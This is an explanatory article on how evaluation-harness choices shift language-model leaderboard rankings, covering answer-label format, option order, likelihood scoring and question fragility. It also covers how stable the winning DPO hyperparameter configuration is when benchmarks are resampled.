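Many leaderboards question every model in the same way instead of tuning the prompt. The software and settings they use are called the evaluation harness. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested how much the choice of harness matters, using 12 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Every model answered every question under 26 configurations.

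In 24 of them, the model sees the options and writes an answer. These combine four prompt templates with six orders of the options. The other two use likelihood scoring, in which the model sees only the question. The software calculates the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the text of each option, and counts the option with the highest average as the model's answer.

| Template | First place | Winner's accuracy | Lead over second place, in questions |
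|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 87.3% to 88.6% | 158 to 206 |
| Letters in parentheses | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81.5% to 82.5% | 187 to 240 |
| Digits | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60.1% to 62.8% | 91 to 292 |
| Letters with a longer instruction | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74.2% to 75.4% | 7 to 27 |
| Likelihood scoring | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 60.5% to 61.0% | 1 and 3 |

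Four of the 12 models came first at least once, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 27 questions from chance alone. The leads with plain letters, parentheses and digits are far larger than that. The leads with the longer instruction are no larger than one standard deviation, and the two leads under likelihood scoring are practically ties.

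Changing the option labels from letters to digits put qwen3-14b in first place instead of gemma4-31b for every order of the options. With the options in their original order, gemma4-31b led qwen3-14b by 8.1 points with plain letters and trailed it by at least 2.5 points with digits.

This result may reflect how well models follow instructions more than what they know. The software looks for a digit from 1 to 4 in the first eight tokens of the answer and counts the answer as wrong if it finds none, so a model that writes out the correct option without its number gets no credit. One template ends by asking for "the letter only", and the other ends by asking for an answer from 1 to 4. Parupudi recorded how often the software failed to find an answer but left separating these cases from wrong answers to future work.

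Under likelihood scoring, gemma4-31b fell to ninth and tenth place, while mixtral-8x7b, which was eleventh under the reference configuration (plain letters in the original order), rose to first in one case. It led by three questions in that case, so its range from rank 1 to rank 11 depends on that lead, although its rise to near the top does not. It also loses first place if TruthfulQA is left out, which reduces the number of winners from four to three.

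The models were least likely to stay correct on a question when the scoring rule changed. Their average accuracy under the reference configuration was 75%. On average, they were right under all six option orders on 60% of questions, under all four templates on 40%, and under the reference and both likelihood configurations on 31%. The last figure does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, however, because the likelihood configurations also hide the options from the model.

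### A runner-up swap between configurations

A shared configuration can favour one model over another, as Kumar found when complex and ordinary networks shared a learning rate. If each model instead gets its own best configuration, only three of the 66 pairs of models change order relative to the reference ranking, according to the published figures (Kendall's tau of 0.91). The rankings under the other shared configurations agree much less with the reference ranking, with an average tau of 0.42.

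With separate configurations, it is also possible to calculate a runner-up swap for gemma4-31b from the published scores.

| gemma4-31b uses | Its rivals use | Its lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Its best configuration, 88.6% | Their best | +4.5 |
| Its second best, 88.3% | Their best | +4.3 |
| Its best with a different template, 82.5% | Their best | −1.6 |
| Its best with a different template, 82.5% | Their best without plain letters | at least +5.1 |

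The second-best configuration uses the same template with the options in another order, so switching to it barely tests the result. Moving only gemma4-31b to a different template puts it behind three rivals. If plain letters are ruled out for every model, gemma4-31b is clearly ahead again, because its rivals' scores fall even more. All these scores come from the questions used to choose the best configurations, but the leads are large enough that this should matter little.

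### Fragile questions

Parupudi calls a question robust for a model if the model is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and fragile otherwise. Of the questions a model got right under the reference configuration, it got an average of 85% wrong under at least one other. Fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of the score difference between neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

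Gemma4-31b beat llama3.3-70b by 176 questions under the reference configuration. Only 75 questions were robust (answered consistently) for both models, and the models differed on one of them. Parupudi concludes that robust questions do not determine the order of models ranked next to each other, but adds that this does not make the models equally capable.

The definition makes such a result likely, because one failure in 26 is enough to make a question fragile. If model A answers a question correctly under 25 configurations and model B under only one, A is better on that question, but the question counts as fragile for both. Some configurations also lower a model's score almost to chance. The lowest score of gemma4-31b was 31%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Few questions can remain robust after such a configuration, and across the neighbouring pairs only 2% to 9% of the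 questions were robust for both models. A fairer test would compare how often each model answers a question correctly across the configurations.

The experiment also excludes randomness in the answers, because the models always chose the most probable next token. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* measured this randomness for Qwen3-8B by sampling ten answers per question and prompt at temperature 1. In 11.6% of cases, some of the ten were right and others wrong.

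Fragility matters when researchers shorten a benchmark to save computing time, because they often keep the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, and these are more likely to be fragile. With all 3,679 questions, four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration. That number rose to an average of 5.1 with 100 random questions, and to 5.7 with the 100 that best separated the models. Most of the increase therefore came from using fewer questions, and the way researchers chose them added only about 0.6.

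### Which benchmarks go into the average

Which configuration wins can also depend on which benchmarks are averaged. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It compared nine configurations, which combined three learning rates with three values of β, the parameter that controls the trade-off between fitting the preference pairs and staying close to the starting model.

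The researchers used four chat benchmarks, in which another language model judges the answers, and seven with fixed answers or rules, such as mathematics problems. To combine different scales, they standardized each score:

z = (configuration's score − average score on that benchmark) / standard deviation on that benchmark

They averaged z over the benchmarks and noted which configuration came first. They then resampled the benchmarks with replacement and counted how often the same configuration won. If nine configurations were equally likely to win, each would win 11% of the time.

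| Benchmarks in the average | Original winner chosen again, range over five model sizes |
|---|---|
| 4 chat benchmarks | 52.0% to 93.7% |
| All 11 | 48.3% to 70.6% |

The average of the seven other benchmarks was less stable than the chat average at every model size.

Each resample changes the average considerably. With four benchmarks, any given one is missing from (3/4)⁴, or 32%, of resamples. Suppose configuration A leads B by 0.8 and 0.4 standard deviations on two benchmarks and trails by 0.5 on each of the other two. A's average lead is 0.05, and A stays ahead in 59% of resamples. If A led on all four, it would stay ahead in every resample. The chat average is more stable because its benchmarks mostly rank the configurations similarly, with an average correlation of 0.47 to 0.84, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for the other seven.

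These percentages leave out the noise within each benchmark, which can be large. At around 50% accuracy, a score has a standard error of about 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond but half a point on HellaSwag, because GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and HellaSwag has 10,042. Standardizing can make this worse. If all nine configurations were equally good on GPQA-Diamond, dividing by the standard deviation of their scores would scale pure noise to the same size as real differences on another benchmark.

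The researchers also trained each configuration with only one seed, so the results don't capture seed noise. The choice of judge adds further variation. Two judges ranked the configurations very similarly for the four larger models (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but not for the smallest (−0.27).

These are also not always the configurations that a full search would have chosen. The researchers tried 10 to 18 configurations per model but resampled only the nine that all five models shared. For four of the five models, the configuration with the best chat average was not among those nine. The choice of average also matters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 0.0000004 by the chat average but ten times as high by the average of the other seven benchmarks.

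When the original winner loses in a resample, the new winner might be the runner-up or a lower-ranked configuration. The study doesn't report which, or how much the score would fall. The researchers released the benchmark scores for every configuration, so anyone could calculate the drop without new training. However, the study has only one method, so there is no lead over another method to recheck.

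### Compared with gaps on a leaderboard

The gaps between neighbouring models on Parupudi's reference leaderboard give a rough scale for judging these effects. The 11 gaps range from 0 to 8.2 points, with a median of 2.2, and four are smaller than 1 point. The models differ widely in size, so gaps between close competitors are probably smaller.

| Choice | Size of the effect | Leaderboard gaps smaller than the effect |
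|---|---|---|
| Scoring the best prompt on the questions used to pick it | 0.2 to 0.8 points | 2 to 4 of 11 |
| Using SIREN's softmax rule instead of the best prompt | about 1.0 points on average | 4 of 11 |
| Option order, for gemma4-31b with plain letters | up to 1.25 points | 4 of 11 |
| Digits instead of plain letters, for qwen3-14b | 17 points | 11 of 11 |
| Likelihood scoring instead of plain letters, for llama3.3-70b | 22 points | 11 of 11 |
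| Resampling the benchmarks in the DPO study | a different winner in 6% to 52% of resamples | no equivalent in points |

These changes are in one model's score, and part of each can cancel when two models are compared. When qwen3-14b lost 17 points with digits, gemma4-31b lost at least 28, so the difference between their scores changed by at least 10.6 points, which is still more than any gap on the leaderboard. The inflation from prompt search should cancel more completely if every model has a search of the same size, but not entirely, because the inflation is larger for models whose shortlisted prompts have similar scores.
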